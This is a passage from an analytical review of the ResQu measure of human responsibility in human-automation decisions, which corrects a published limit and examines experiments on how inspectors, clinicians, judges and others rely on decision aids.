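Douer and Meyer generalise from their example in two propositions. Under Proposition 1, the human share falls steadily as the automation's sensitivity rises, and rises steadily as the human's sensitivity rises. Proposition 2 covers the case where the human and the automation attach the same payoffs to the outcomes. If R is the automation's sensitivity divided by the human's, the human share approaches 0 as R grows without limit and 1 as R approaches 0.

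As the aid's sensitivity grows, its true-positive rate approaches 1 and its false-positive rate approaches 0. The inspector's criterion after a red light therefore falls towards 0, and her criterion after a green light grows without limit. Her cutoffs move outwards until she rejects practically every red-light part and accepts practically every green-light one. The numerator H(X|Y) approaches 0, but the denominator stays positive because she still rejects about 40 percent of parts. The human share therefore approaches 0.

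When the human's evidence follows bell curves, the human share approaches 0 as the automation improves but never reaches it, because an extremely short part could always justify overruling a red light. The dairy operator whom Douer and colleagues studied had a share of exactly 0 because his evidence had only two possible strengths, and neither could outweigh such a reliable sensor.

If the inspector improves while the aid stays the same, her two values of the criterion β don't change. Each cutoff is ln β / d′, so both move towards 0 as her d′ grows. In the limit she uses a single cutoff and ignores the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that her choices become independent of the light, so that H(X|Y) equals H(X) and her share is 1.

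The last step is mistaken because an inspector can ignore the light and still make choices that are statistically dependent on it. Suppose she is perfect and rejects exactly the defective parts. The accurate aid shows red for most defective parts and green for most intact ones, so its light still predicts her choices. She rejects 82 percent of red-light parts and 9 percent of green-light parts without looking at the colour. Her choices correlate with the light because both depend on whether the part is defective.

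The correct limit is easy to derive. Let T be the true state of the part, defective or intact. As the inspector's sensitivity grows without limit, her errors disappear and her choice X becomes identical to T. Substituting T for X in the formula gives

Resp → H(T|Y) / H(T) = 1 − I(T;Y) / H(T).

The limit is the fraction of the uncertainty about the *part* that remains once the light is known. At a base rate of 0.4, the initial uncertainty, H(T), is 0.971 bits. The calculation for each aid follows.

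| | Less accurate aid (d′ = 1) | Accurate aid (d′ = 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a red light | 0.462 | 0.425 |
| Probability of a defect after red | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Uncertainty about the part after red | 0.972 bits | 0.673 bits |
| Probability of a defect after green | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty about the part after green | 0.777 bits | 0.426 bits |
| Average remaining uncertainty, H(T\|Y) | 0.867 bits | 0.531 bits |
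| Limit of the human share | 0.89 | 0.55 |

A perfect inspector working with the accurate aid therefore has a share of 0.55, even though she would have made every decision the same way without it.

The human share approaches 1 if R falls because the aid gets worse. As the aid's sensitivity goes to 0, its light becomes random and carries no information about the part or the inspector's choice. So the claimed limit holds when the aid becomes useless, but fails when the inspector becomes perfect while the aid still works. R approaches 0 in both cases, so R alone doesn't determine the limit of the human share.

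The problem is not visible in the published graphs because they stop at a sensitivity (d′) of 3. Any operator they show with at least three times the module's sensitivity is therefore paired with a module whose d′ is 1 or less. For a module that weak, the true limit is still about 0.9 or higher, so the curve looks much like one approaching 1.

Half of Proposition 1 rests on the same faulty step. Making the inspector more sensitive weakens the link between her choices and the light in one way, because she pays less attention to the colour. It strengthens the link in another, because her choices follow the truth more closely and the light follows it too. The published proof takes account only of the first effect. In the inspection task the first effect is the larger at every sensitivity calculated here:

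| Inspector's d′ | Share with the less accurate aid | Share with the accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 2.3 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.89 | 0.55 |

The inspector's share of responsibility rises with her ability (Proposition 1), but the aid's accuracy limits how high it can go. If the factory replaces the aid with a more accurate one, that limit falls, even for a perfect inspector.

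The correction changes how to interpret a middling share. In their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer explain that a share of 1 means the system made no real contribution to the action. But a share of 0.55 doesn't necessarily mean that the system contributed a good deal. Shares below 1 largely reflect reliance on the light for the less accurate inspector, but the perfect inspector can have such shares without relying on it at all. We can't tell these two cases apart from the share alone.

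### An operator who misjudges the aid

Douer and Meyer describe an operator with full knowledge of the aid as a best case and suggest that designers calculate what happens when, for example, people underestimate the automation.

If the inspector with d′ = 1 has the accurate aid but believes it is the less accurate one, and is otherwise rational, she uses the cutoffs that suit the less accurate aid, −0.81 and +0.81. She then accepts about 15 percent of red-light parts and rejects 12 percent of green-light ones. Her share is 0.57 instead of 0.12. Her expected score drops to 61.3 points per 100 parts, well below the 70.0 she would earn by obeying the light without looking at the parts. Students in the laboratory also kept a much larger share than predicted when they were poor at the visual task and had an accurate aid.

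She can avoid this mistake if she can see how the aid has performed in the past, but often nobody can. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a rational forecaster who can compare an AI's predictions with her own but doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. For example, a scientist might be able to ask a language model about hundreds of possible experiments but run only a few. Byun and Wilder ask when the forecaster can find a rule for using the AI that, whichever level of AI quality she considers possible is the true one, never does worse on average than ignoring the AI and sometimes does better.

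If a forecaster knew the AI's quality, almost any new information in its predictions would help her. If she doesn't know it, whether the predictions help depends on how her errors correlate with the AI's. When the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and she is willing to assume that the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth, she can improve her forecast by adding a small multiple of the part of the AI's forecast that she could not have predicted from her own. When the errors are positively correlated, this is safe only if the AI is good enough, or her own forecasts poor enough, to make up for the shared errors.

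The ResQu calculation assumes that human and automation errors are uncorrelated, which is barely within the easy case. Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found positively correlated errors. Asking the language model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. An operator might therefore have good reason not to use much of the advice from an excellent but unfamiliar AI. Her share of responsibility could then stay well above the ResQu model's prediction even if she acts rationally.

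Meyer and Kuchar warned that their own figures for the benefit of an aid are probably too high, because people and aids often receive correlated information in practice. Correlated information also affects the human share directly, since it makes the person and the aid agree more often whether or not either influences the other.

A person may also fail to notice the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of what she knows, although both draw partly on the same sources. For example, a doctor counts the same evidence twice if she adds a worrying test result to an AI's diagnosis without realising that the AI has already taken the result into account.

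Amin and colleagues then consider an AI that improves while the person keeps using it in the same way. If little of the AI's information duplicates hers, she benefits from even a weak AI, and for a time the two together do better than either alone. If more of it does, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. If most of it does, having her decide with the AI's advice is never the best option, and either she or the AI should decide alone. In all three cases, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with her. If the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the fraction of its information that duplicates hers stays roughly constant as it becomes more capable.

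The ResQu prediction describes a rational operator who knows how reliable her aid is. She can never do worse than the aid alone, because she overrules it only when the evidence justifies it. As the aid improves, her share shrinks and she becomes superfluous but harmless. But an operator who double-counts evidence, or who underestimates the aid as the inspector did, keeps more influence, and that influence makes the decision worse.

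## Do operators contribute as much as the model says they should?

The shares calculated so far are for a rational operator who knows how good her aid is. To test real people, Douer and Meyer gave the inspection task to 90 students in two experiments and calculated their measured responsibility from the decisions they made. The measured values were fairly close to the predictions in most conditions. But when the parts were hard to tell apart and the aid was accurate, the students' share was more than three times the predicted one, and they would have done better if they had followed the light.

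### The inspection task in the laboratory

Sixty students took part in the first experiment, half with a sensitivity of d′ = 1 and half with d′ = 2.3. Each student judged 100 parts with the less accurate aid and 100 with the more accurate one, in an order that varied between students. The students knew that only the second 50 parts with each aid would count. After every decision, the screen showed whether they had been right and how many points they had won or lost. The rectangle representing the part appeared in a new place each time, which made it hard to mark a cutoff with a finger on the screen. Everyone earned 40 shekels, and one student in each group won another 100 in a draw weighted by score.

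The second experiment tested the prediction that an aid tuned to guard against a different mistake leaves more of the decision to the operator. Thirty other students, all with d′ = 1, worked with two aids, both with d′ = 2.3. One used the criterion that suited the students' payoffs (β = 1). The other used β = 0.03 and so showed red for nearly four in five parts.

| Experiment | Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Aid's β | Predicted share | Measured share | Best joint d′ | Measured joint d′ |
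|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 12% | 43% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 73% | 85% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

As the model predicts, students' measured share of responsibility was smaller when the aid was better and larger when they themselves were better. The second experiment also supported the less obvious prediction about the criterion, since the same students' share was 43 percent with one accurate aid and 85 percent with the other.

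The model predicted the sizes of these changes less well. Replacing the less accurate aid with the accurate one should have cut the share of responsibility by 57 points for the less accurate students and 40 points for the accurate ones, but the actual cuts were 31 and 25 points. The students' share was larger than predicted in every condition but one. The largest excess in the first experiment was 34 points, and a new group in the same condition in the second experiment exceeded the prediction by 31 points.

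### Where the extra share came from

The last two columns of the table give the joint sensitivity, the d′ that a student and an aid reach together. For a person with sensitivity h and a binary aid with sensitivity a, the highest joint sensitivity is roughly

√(h² + a² − 0.3ha).

Douer and Meyer print the last term with both sensitivities squared, but under that formula the ceiling for two accurate detectors would be 1.5, not the 3.0 they report.

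When the less accurate students used the accurate aid, a larger human share of responsibility went with worse decisions. Their joint sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone. A student who ignored the rectangle and followed the light would have done better than the average student who tried to combine the two.

This happened because the students didn't adjust their cutoffs enough in response to the aid. Researchers call responding when an aid raises an alarm *compliance*, and holding back when it is silent *reliance*. In the factory, a compliant inspector rejects red-lit parts readily, and a reliant one rejects green-lit parts only on very strong evidence. A rational inspector with d′ = 1 and the accurate aid puts her cutoffs at −1.95 after red and +1.95 after green. In the second experiment, the students put theirs at about −1 and +1, so they moved them in the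 right direction under both colours, but only about half as far as they should have.

These cutoffs account for nearly all of the extra share. With an aid that has d′ = 2.3 and β = 1, a student who uses them accepts 11 percent of red-lit parts and rejects 9 percent of green-lit ones. Those rates leave 0.498 bits of uncertainty about her choice after red and 0.429 after green, so

H(X|Y) = (0.425 × 0.498) + (0.575 × 0.429) ≈ 0.458 bits.

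Her choices overall have an entropy of 0.985 bits, which makes her share 0.47. The measured values were 0.46 and 0.43.

The extra influence lowers the expected score. A rational inspector goes against the light on 1.6 parts in 100. A student with the same cutoffs of −1 and +1 does so on almost 10, correcting the aid on about 4 and introducing a mistake of her own on about 6. She can expect 65 points per 100 parts, compared with 70.0 for obeying the light and 70.7 for making the best use of both the light and her own judgment.

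With the badly tuned aid, the students strayed from the best cutoff mainly when it showed green. The best cutoff after green was about +4.6, but they used +0.6. At +0.6, a student rejects about 14 percent of green-lit parts, although fewer than 1 percent of them are defective. After red, when the students had to depend mostly on their own judgement, their average cutoff of −0.1 was close to the ideal of −0.4. Compliance was therefore nearly right, and reliance was far too low. Because red lights were so common, the measured share still came within 12 points of the prediction.

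The table may understate how much the students' contribution with the accurate aid exceeded what the model prescribes. Douer and Meyer set each student's d′ by choosing how far the two distributions of length overlapped, but a student who cannot judge length perfectly by eye will have a lower d′. Every part came with a light, so the experiments did not measure how well the students did unaided. The accurate students reached a d′ of only 2.1 with the less accurate aid, although their own was nominally 2.3. If real sensitivities were lower than the nominal ones, a rational student would have left even more to the accurate aid than the model predicted.

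### What a correlation of 0.98 means

Across the six condition means, Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured shares, and they conclude that the model can predict actual behaviour as well as prescribe it. The correlation is correct. But a correlation measures how closely points lie along *some* straight line, which need not be the line on which prediction and measurement are equal. The line that best fits these six points is

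measured share ≈ 0.37 + 0.58 × predicted share.

On average, the students' measured share was 66 percent, compared with the 50 percent the model predicts. The measured share rises by only about 6 points for every 10-point rise in the predicted share, so the gap is larger where the model predicts a smaller share. On the fitted line, the two shares are equal at about 88 percent, near the highest prediction in the table.

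There are also only six data points, and two of them come from running the same condition twice. The repetition is useful evidence that the large deviation was not due to chance, but it leaves only five distinct settings. Because the results are averaged over 15 or more students, they give little indication of how much one operator might differ from the rest.

The misfit matters less for comparing aids than for estimating how much people will contribute. A factory can expect the model to rank two aids correctly by how much of the decision they leave to its inspectors. But it cannot rely on a prediction of 12 percent to conclude that its inspectors will contribute almost nothing, because people in that position may contribute nearly half. The error is greatest for superior aids, where people have reason to ask whether the person still matters.

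### Why people hold on to a decision

Douer and Meyer attribute the excess to overconfidence. They believe the less accurate students overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's, as people in earlier experiments, particularly poor performers, had done.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) casts doubt on this explanation. In the experiment, 80 students sorted products by length, first alone and then with an aid. Alone, they had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. Half then worked with a strong aid (d′ = 2.6) and half with a weak one (d′ = 1.05). Within each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right, and others did not.

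Without feedback, students with the strong aid reached a joint sensitivity of only 2.0. Feedback raised it to 2.5, still slightly below the aid's own. With the weak aid they reached 1.6 with or without feedback, which was worse than they had done alone. Wiczorek and Meyer found that students' confidence in the unaided task predicted neither compliance nor reliance, although the surest students should have used the aid least if confidence explained how people use aids. Students who trusted the aid more after training did rely on it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.31).

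They propose instead that people treat the job as teamwork. An operator given a task and an assistant feels that both should contribute, so she relies somewhat on even a poor assistant and still uses some of her own judgment with an excellent one. This would explain why the students in Douer and Meyer's experiments moved their cutoffs partway with every aid. Those students also had another reason to keep judging for themselves, because they had been asked to compare two aids that the factory was thinking of buying.

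The evidence that students over-used the weak aid is less convincing than the evidence that they under-used the strong one. Wiczorek and Meyer assume that a person should ignore an aid weaker than herself, but even a weak aid carries some information. The best joint sensitivity, by the formula above, was about 1.9, a little better than working alone. To reach it, a student would have to shift her cutoff by about 0.5 in each direction. With feedback, students shifted theirs by an average of 0.6 after red and 0.5 after green. They gave the weak aid about the right weight on average and still did worse than before, so something else must have caused some of the loss, perhaps inconsistent cutoffs or less careful looking.

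The students in Douer and Meyer's experiments got feedback after every decision and still overruled the accurate aid too often, possibly because they had too little to learn from. A student who overrules the aid on 10 parts in 100 does so about five times in a practice block of 50, and perhaps three of the five turn out badly. To discover that her overrides are doing harm, she would have to tally them separately, and even then she would have too few to be sure.

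People commonly under-use good aids in other tasks too. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, conclude from earlier research that people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. They studied a simulated ship whose navigator must turn to avoid another vessel. In an earlier version of the task, an aid recommended the better direction 87 percent of the time, and people followed it 71 percent of the time. Someone with no better information does best by following such an aid every time, so even following it 87 percent of the time would have been too little.

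The navigators refused the aid's advice more often when it conflicted with a rule of the sea they knew, which tells the giving-way ship to turn right and pass behind the other. They followed the advice in 89 percent of cases when it agreed with the rule. When it told them to turn left, they followed it in 63 percent of cases, and the ships passed closer together. In the new experiments, Pharmer and colleagues changed the aid to take the rule into account and told people about this before they began. Compliance rose, but the design cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the changed advice. Displaying the aid's confidence next to each recommendation brought no improvement.

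People may also overreact to an aid's mistakes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, review evidence that many users expect automation to be perfect, so a visible error lowers their estimate of its reliability more than it should. In their second experiment, they mixed aids of different reliability at random, which made it hard to keep track of how reliable each one was. People's performance then depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether the particular suggestion was right.

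### Following wrong advice

A large body of research describes the opposite failure, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and discount evidence against them. It can produce errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. In signal detection terms, the first come from too much compliance and the second from too much reliance.

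Over-reliance on an aid is hard to establish. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this definition, the rational inspector over-relies nearly every time the aid is wrong. The accurate aid misclassifies 12.5 parts in 100, and with d′ = 1 she overrules only 7 percent of those mistakes, because what she sees is rarely strong enough evidence to justify overruling the aid. A student with cutoffs at −1 and +1 over-relies less, catching 31 percent of the mistakes. But she scores worse than the rational inspector because she also rejects 7 percent of the correct signals, compared with the inspector's 0.7 percent, and there are seven correct signals for every mistake.

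How often people follow wrong advice is therefore informative only alongside how well they could have judged without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) made this comparison by having 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in view. In about 7 percent of cases, an expert abandoned a correct initial answer for the AI's wrong one. Overall, the experts still did better with the AI.

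Half of the images came with a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI's estimates. Experts with more professional experience relied on them less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

Other medical experiments have found far stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The 10 correct suggestions at the start gave the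 radiologists good reason to trust the product, so the experiment shows how quickly people can learn to defer more than how often they are misled in a clinic.

Other research also shows an advantage for experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses and incorrect advice made them worse than having no advice. It adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is difficult to check. Someone with less expertise has weaker evidence of her own, and her share of responsibility would also be smaller under the ResQu model. Part of the difference between juniors and experts may therefore be reasonable deference to a system that is usually right.

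Effort matters in clerical work too, where people could often spot errors if they looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. The model's rational operator inspects the part without effort, and her payoffs depend only on whether decisions are right or wrong. If looking takes effort, leaving the decision to the aid can be sensible for the worker even when it is bad for her employer, and her share of responsibility will be smaller than the model predicts.

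People can also use an aid differently depending on what they know about its testing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave a first answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They did so in 8.5 percent of trials after reading that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent after reading that testing was still under way. A comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries barely responded to this difference.

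In the easier rounds, the comparison group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference to the cadets' training, but they surveyed the two groups three years apart, and the cadets also knew more about AI. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and infer that distrusting good advice is a much more common failing than following bad advice. The 45 percent figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, so there was nothing to change. It rests on 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice. That total should be about 524, since 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and four in nine of those rounds included AI advice.

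### Advice in conversation

People can question and argue with a language model's advice, which might help them notice when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer to each question. Its answers were always right for some participants, always wrong for others, and right half the time for a third group.

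When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable model 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right only 38 percent. People could not tell good advice from bad just by talking to the model. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They also went along with language models more often than with human advisers (83 percent versus 65 percent).

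The tasks differ in how much people could judge for themselves, which may explain why these results look like the reverse of the factory students' stubbornness. The students saw a rectangle for every part, so they could always form an opinion. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult. In a preliminary test, undergraduates answered 47 percent of them correctly, no better than tossing a coin. People with so little evidence of their own have little reason to resist an adviser, unless they discover that it is unreliable.

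Working physicians seem less easily influenced, at least in one setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. If the specialists had copied its assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from those of colleagues without the chatbot. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot changed individual decisions in ways that cancelled out across the group.

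Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI's recommendations. Some participants read that the system could make errors, others read that they were responsible for the decision, and a third group received only general information. Those who had read about errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but those who had read about their responsibility did not. Across the experiment, people who checked more chose more suitable applicants. Assigning people role responsibility therefore did not lead them to do the checking that would have increased their causal responsibility.

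### The human share in a bail court

Hardly any of these studies report a human share, but readers can calculate one from a table of recommendations against final decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) includes such a table from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or may leave on a signed promise to return (a signature bond). A risk assessment tool scores the person's chances of missing court or committing a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases, in which the decisions were as follows:

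| | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses signature bond | 543 | 162 | 705 |
| Judge chooses cash bail | 70 | 173 | 243 |
| Total | 613 | 335 | 948 |

When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 70 of 613 cases, or 11.4 percent, which leaves 0.512 bits of uncertainty about the decision. When it recommended cash bail, the judge agreed in 173 of 335 cases, or 51.6 percent. That is almost a coin toss and leaves 0.999 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is

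H(X|Y) = (613/948 × 0.512) + (335/948 × 0.999) ≈ 0.684 bits.

The judge imposed cash bail in 25.6 percent of all cases, so H(X) is 0.821 bits and the human share is 0.684 / 0.821, or 0.83.

The trial also allows a comparison that a factory log could not, because in another 943 cases the tool produced a recommendation that the judge never saw.

| | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail | Total |
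|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses signature bond | 510 | 195 | 705 |
| Judge chooses cash bail | 89 | 149 | 238 |
| Total | 599 | 344 | 943 |

When the judge did not see the recommendation, the same steps give a human share of 0.745 / 0.815, or 0.91. The share is below 1 even though an unseen recommendation cannot have influenced the decision, because the tool uses a person's age and criminal record, and a judge who considers similar facts will often reach the same conclusion. Only the drop from 0.91 to 0.83 can come from showing the recommendation. The 95 percent interval for that drop is roughly 0.02 to 0.14, so the effect is probably real but small. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider research on courts and likewise concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing.

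These shares use the short formula. The general definition also requires including the tool's risk scores and the facts it took as inputs, which would lower the share in both groups.

The students' large share made their decisions worse because they overruled an aid that was much better than they were, but the judge's large share did not do similar harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation left the judge's misclassification rate unchanged, and that following the tool in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The tool would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have caused no trouble.

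We can't tell whether the judge contributed as much as a rational judge should. To calculate that theoretical share, we would need to know how well the judge and the tool can each tell risky cases from safe ones. The court's records don't show this, because nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. In the dairy study, by contrast, Douer and colleagues calculated a theoretical share of zero for the control-room operator but did not measure how often operators overruled the sensor.

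## Do people judge responsibility the way the model measures it?

Students who had just worked with an aid judged fairly accurately how much they had depended on it, and their answers closely followed the measured human share. But when people judge a bad outcome, they often assign most of the responsibility to the human, even if the human's measured share is zero.

### How students rated their own contribution

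After finishing with each aid, the students in Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments rated six statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Two statements concerned ability: whether the aid could tell intact parts from faulty ones, and whether the student could do so alone. Three concerned the student's contribution:

- I used the aid's signals to decide what to do.
- I relied on those signals more than on my own ability.
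- The aid contributed little, and I could have done about as well without it.

Douer and Meyer reversed the scores for use and reliance, so that a high number always meant a large contribution by the student. They averaged all three scores to get the student's subjective responsibility. They treated agreement with the sixth statement, that a human with such an aid "remains responsible for the classification process", as a rating of another person's responsibility.

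| Experiment | Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Aid's β | Measured share | Own contribution (1–7) | Another person's responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 43% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 85% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Across the six conditions, students' average ratings of their own contribution correlate at 0.94 with the measured share and at 0.98 with the share the model predicts for a rational inspector. With only six averages, the difference could easily be chance, but it could also mean that students based their ratings on how good they and the aid were rather than on what they had actually done.

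Douer and Meyer tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through variables in between. In the first experiment, about 36 percent of the effect of the condition on students' ratings passed through their opinion of the aid, 20 percent through their measured share, and 15 percent through their opinion of their own ability. In the second experiment, about 71 percent passed through the opinion of the aid and 21 percent through the measured share. They conclude that people judge their contribution mainly by how good the aid seems.

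The analysis probably understates the role of actual behaviour. The researchers estimated each student's share from only 50 decisions, so the estimate could easily be off by 0.2. Such random error makes a real influence look weaker. Students also rated the aid and their own contribution on the same form, which tends to make the two ratings agree.

The three statements about contribution may also not measure responsibility at all, since none of them mentions it. They mostly concern use of the aid, which is close to what the ResQu measure captures. The correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that people know roughly how much they rely on an aid, but not that they would divide responsibility in the same proportions. A pilot could truthfully say that she followed her instruments throughout a night flight and still consider herself fully responsible for it.

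On the only statement that uses the word "responsible", students rated another person higher than themselves in every condition, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Douer and Meyer nevertheless conclude that students judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own. They base this on normalised averages, which put both sets of ratings on a scale with the same centre and spread. Normalising removes the difference in level that would show whether people hold others more responsible. The second experiment had only two conditions, so the normalised ratings had to be identical as long as both sets put the conditions in the same order. For the same reason, the identical normalised values for subjective and measured responsibility in that experiment mean little.

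In the dairy paper, Douer and Meyer cite the same laboratory study as evidence that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves. The raw ratings fit that description better. But the statement about another person was also worded differently, so the gap could come from the word "responsible" rather than from the change of person.

### One person acts and another watches

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) reports a later experiment with 60 engineering students in 30 pairs. One member of each pair, the actor, did the inspection task. The other, the observer, sat behind the actor and could see each part, the light, the actor's choice and whether it was correct. All the actors had a nominal sensitivity of d′ = 1, and each pair worked with both the less accurate and the accurate aid. The two students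 could not talk, and they filled in identical questionnaires in separate places. The questionnaires used the same statements as before, but with "the human" in place of "I".

| | Less accurate aid (d′ = 1) | Accurate aid (d′ = 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share | 69% | 12% |
| Measured share | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of the human contribution (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the human contribution (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

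Observers did not assign significantly more responsibility overall than actors did. They rated the actor's contribution 0.6 points higher than the actor did when the aid was accurate, but 0.3 points lower when it was not. Observers' ratings therefore differed less between the two aids than actors' ratings did, and this result was statistically significant. When asked at the end which aid the actor had relied on more, actors said they had relied much more on the accurate one, while observers thought the difference was slight.

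Actors seem to have judged the change better than observers. If the 1-to-7 rating scale is converted to shares from 0 to 1, the actors' ratings fell by 0.33 between the two aids and the observers' by 0.18, while the measured share fell by 0.32. Students may not have used the scale this way, but the comparison gives an idea of how much of the change observers missed.

Douer and Meyer relate this to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and abilities and overlook their circumstances. A simpler explanation is that observers may judge by how often the actor and the light agree. An observer who sees an actor reject a red-lit part can't tell whether the actor followed the light or would have rejected the part anyway. The average response rates in the paper imply that actors agreed with the less accurate light about 71 percent of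 the time and with the accurate one about 85 percent. An observer who judged by agreement alone would reasonably see only a moderate difference.

The results also don't fit the researchers' hypothesis that observers would overrate the actor's responsibility mainly with the less accurate aid. With that aid, observers rated the actor's contribution lower than the actor did. The researchers still count the hypothesis as supported for that aid because of the ratings of *ability*. Actors thought they were better than the aid, although the two were equally good, while observers who saw that aid first rated it slightly above the actor.

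### Who ruined the milk?

The laboratory observers had watched 100 decisions with each aid, but managers usually hear about an operator's work when something goes wrong. Douer and colleagues examined that situation at the dairy. Alerts that a milk tank was empty were so reliable that the best policy was to flush the tank with detergent every time, so the operator's share of responsibility was zero.

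The researchers described three incidents to five people who worked there: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. Each rated how properly the operator in the story had acted, from 1 to 5, and how responsible he was for the loss, from 0 to 100 percent.

In the first incident, an alert arrives on a busy morning for a tank that the shift supervisor filled half an hour earlier. The supervisor is away from the control room. The operator flushes the tank at once, and the dairy has to throw away about 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. The real operator thought the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility, because the alerts are very reliable and many arrive every day. The other four held him fully responsible. The supervisor and both managers said he should have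 consulted the shift supervisor first.

Consulting about every alert would be a poor policy. The dairy's 30 tanks produce about 3,900 alerts a month, of which one is false on average. Since a wrong flush costs 5,040 shekels on average, calling before every flush would be worthwhile only if each call cost less than about 1.30 shekels.

But the criticism has some force in this case. A full tank lasts about four hours, so someone who knew that it had been full half an hour earlier would have had good reason to doubt the alert. By the study's figures, checking is worthwhile once the operator has evidence that is about 600 times as likely with a full tank as with an empty one. A general impression that is right nine times in ten is far weaker evidence than that, but a clear memory of a recent refill might be enough. The calculation treats all the operator's judgements as 90 percent reliable, so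 it leaves out the occasions when he has good reason to overrule the sensor. If such occasions arise, a rational operator's share of responsibility is slightly above zero.

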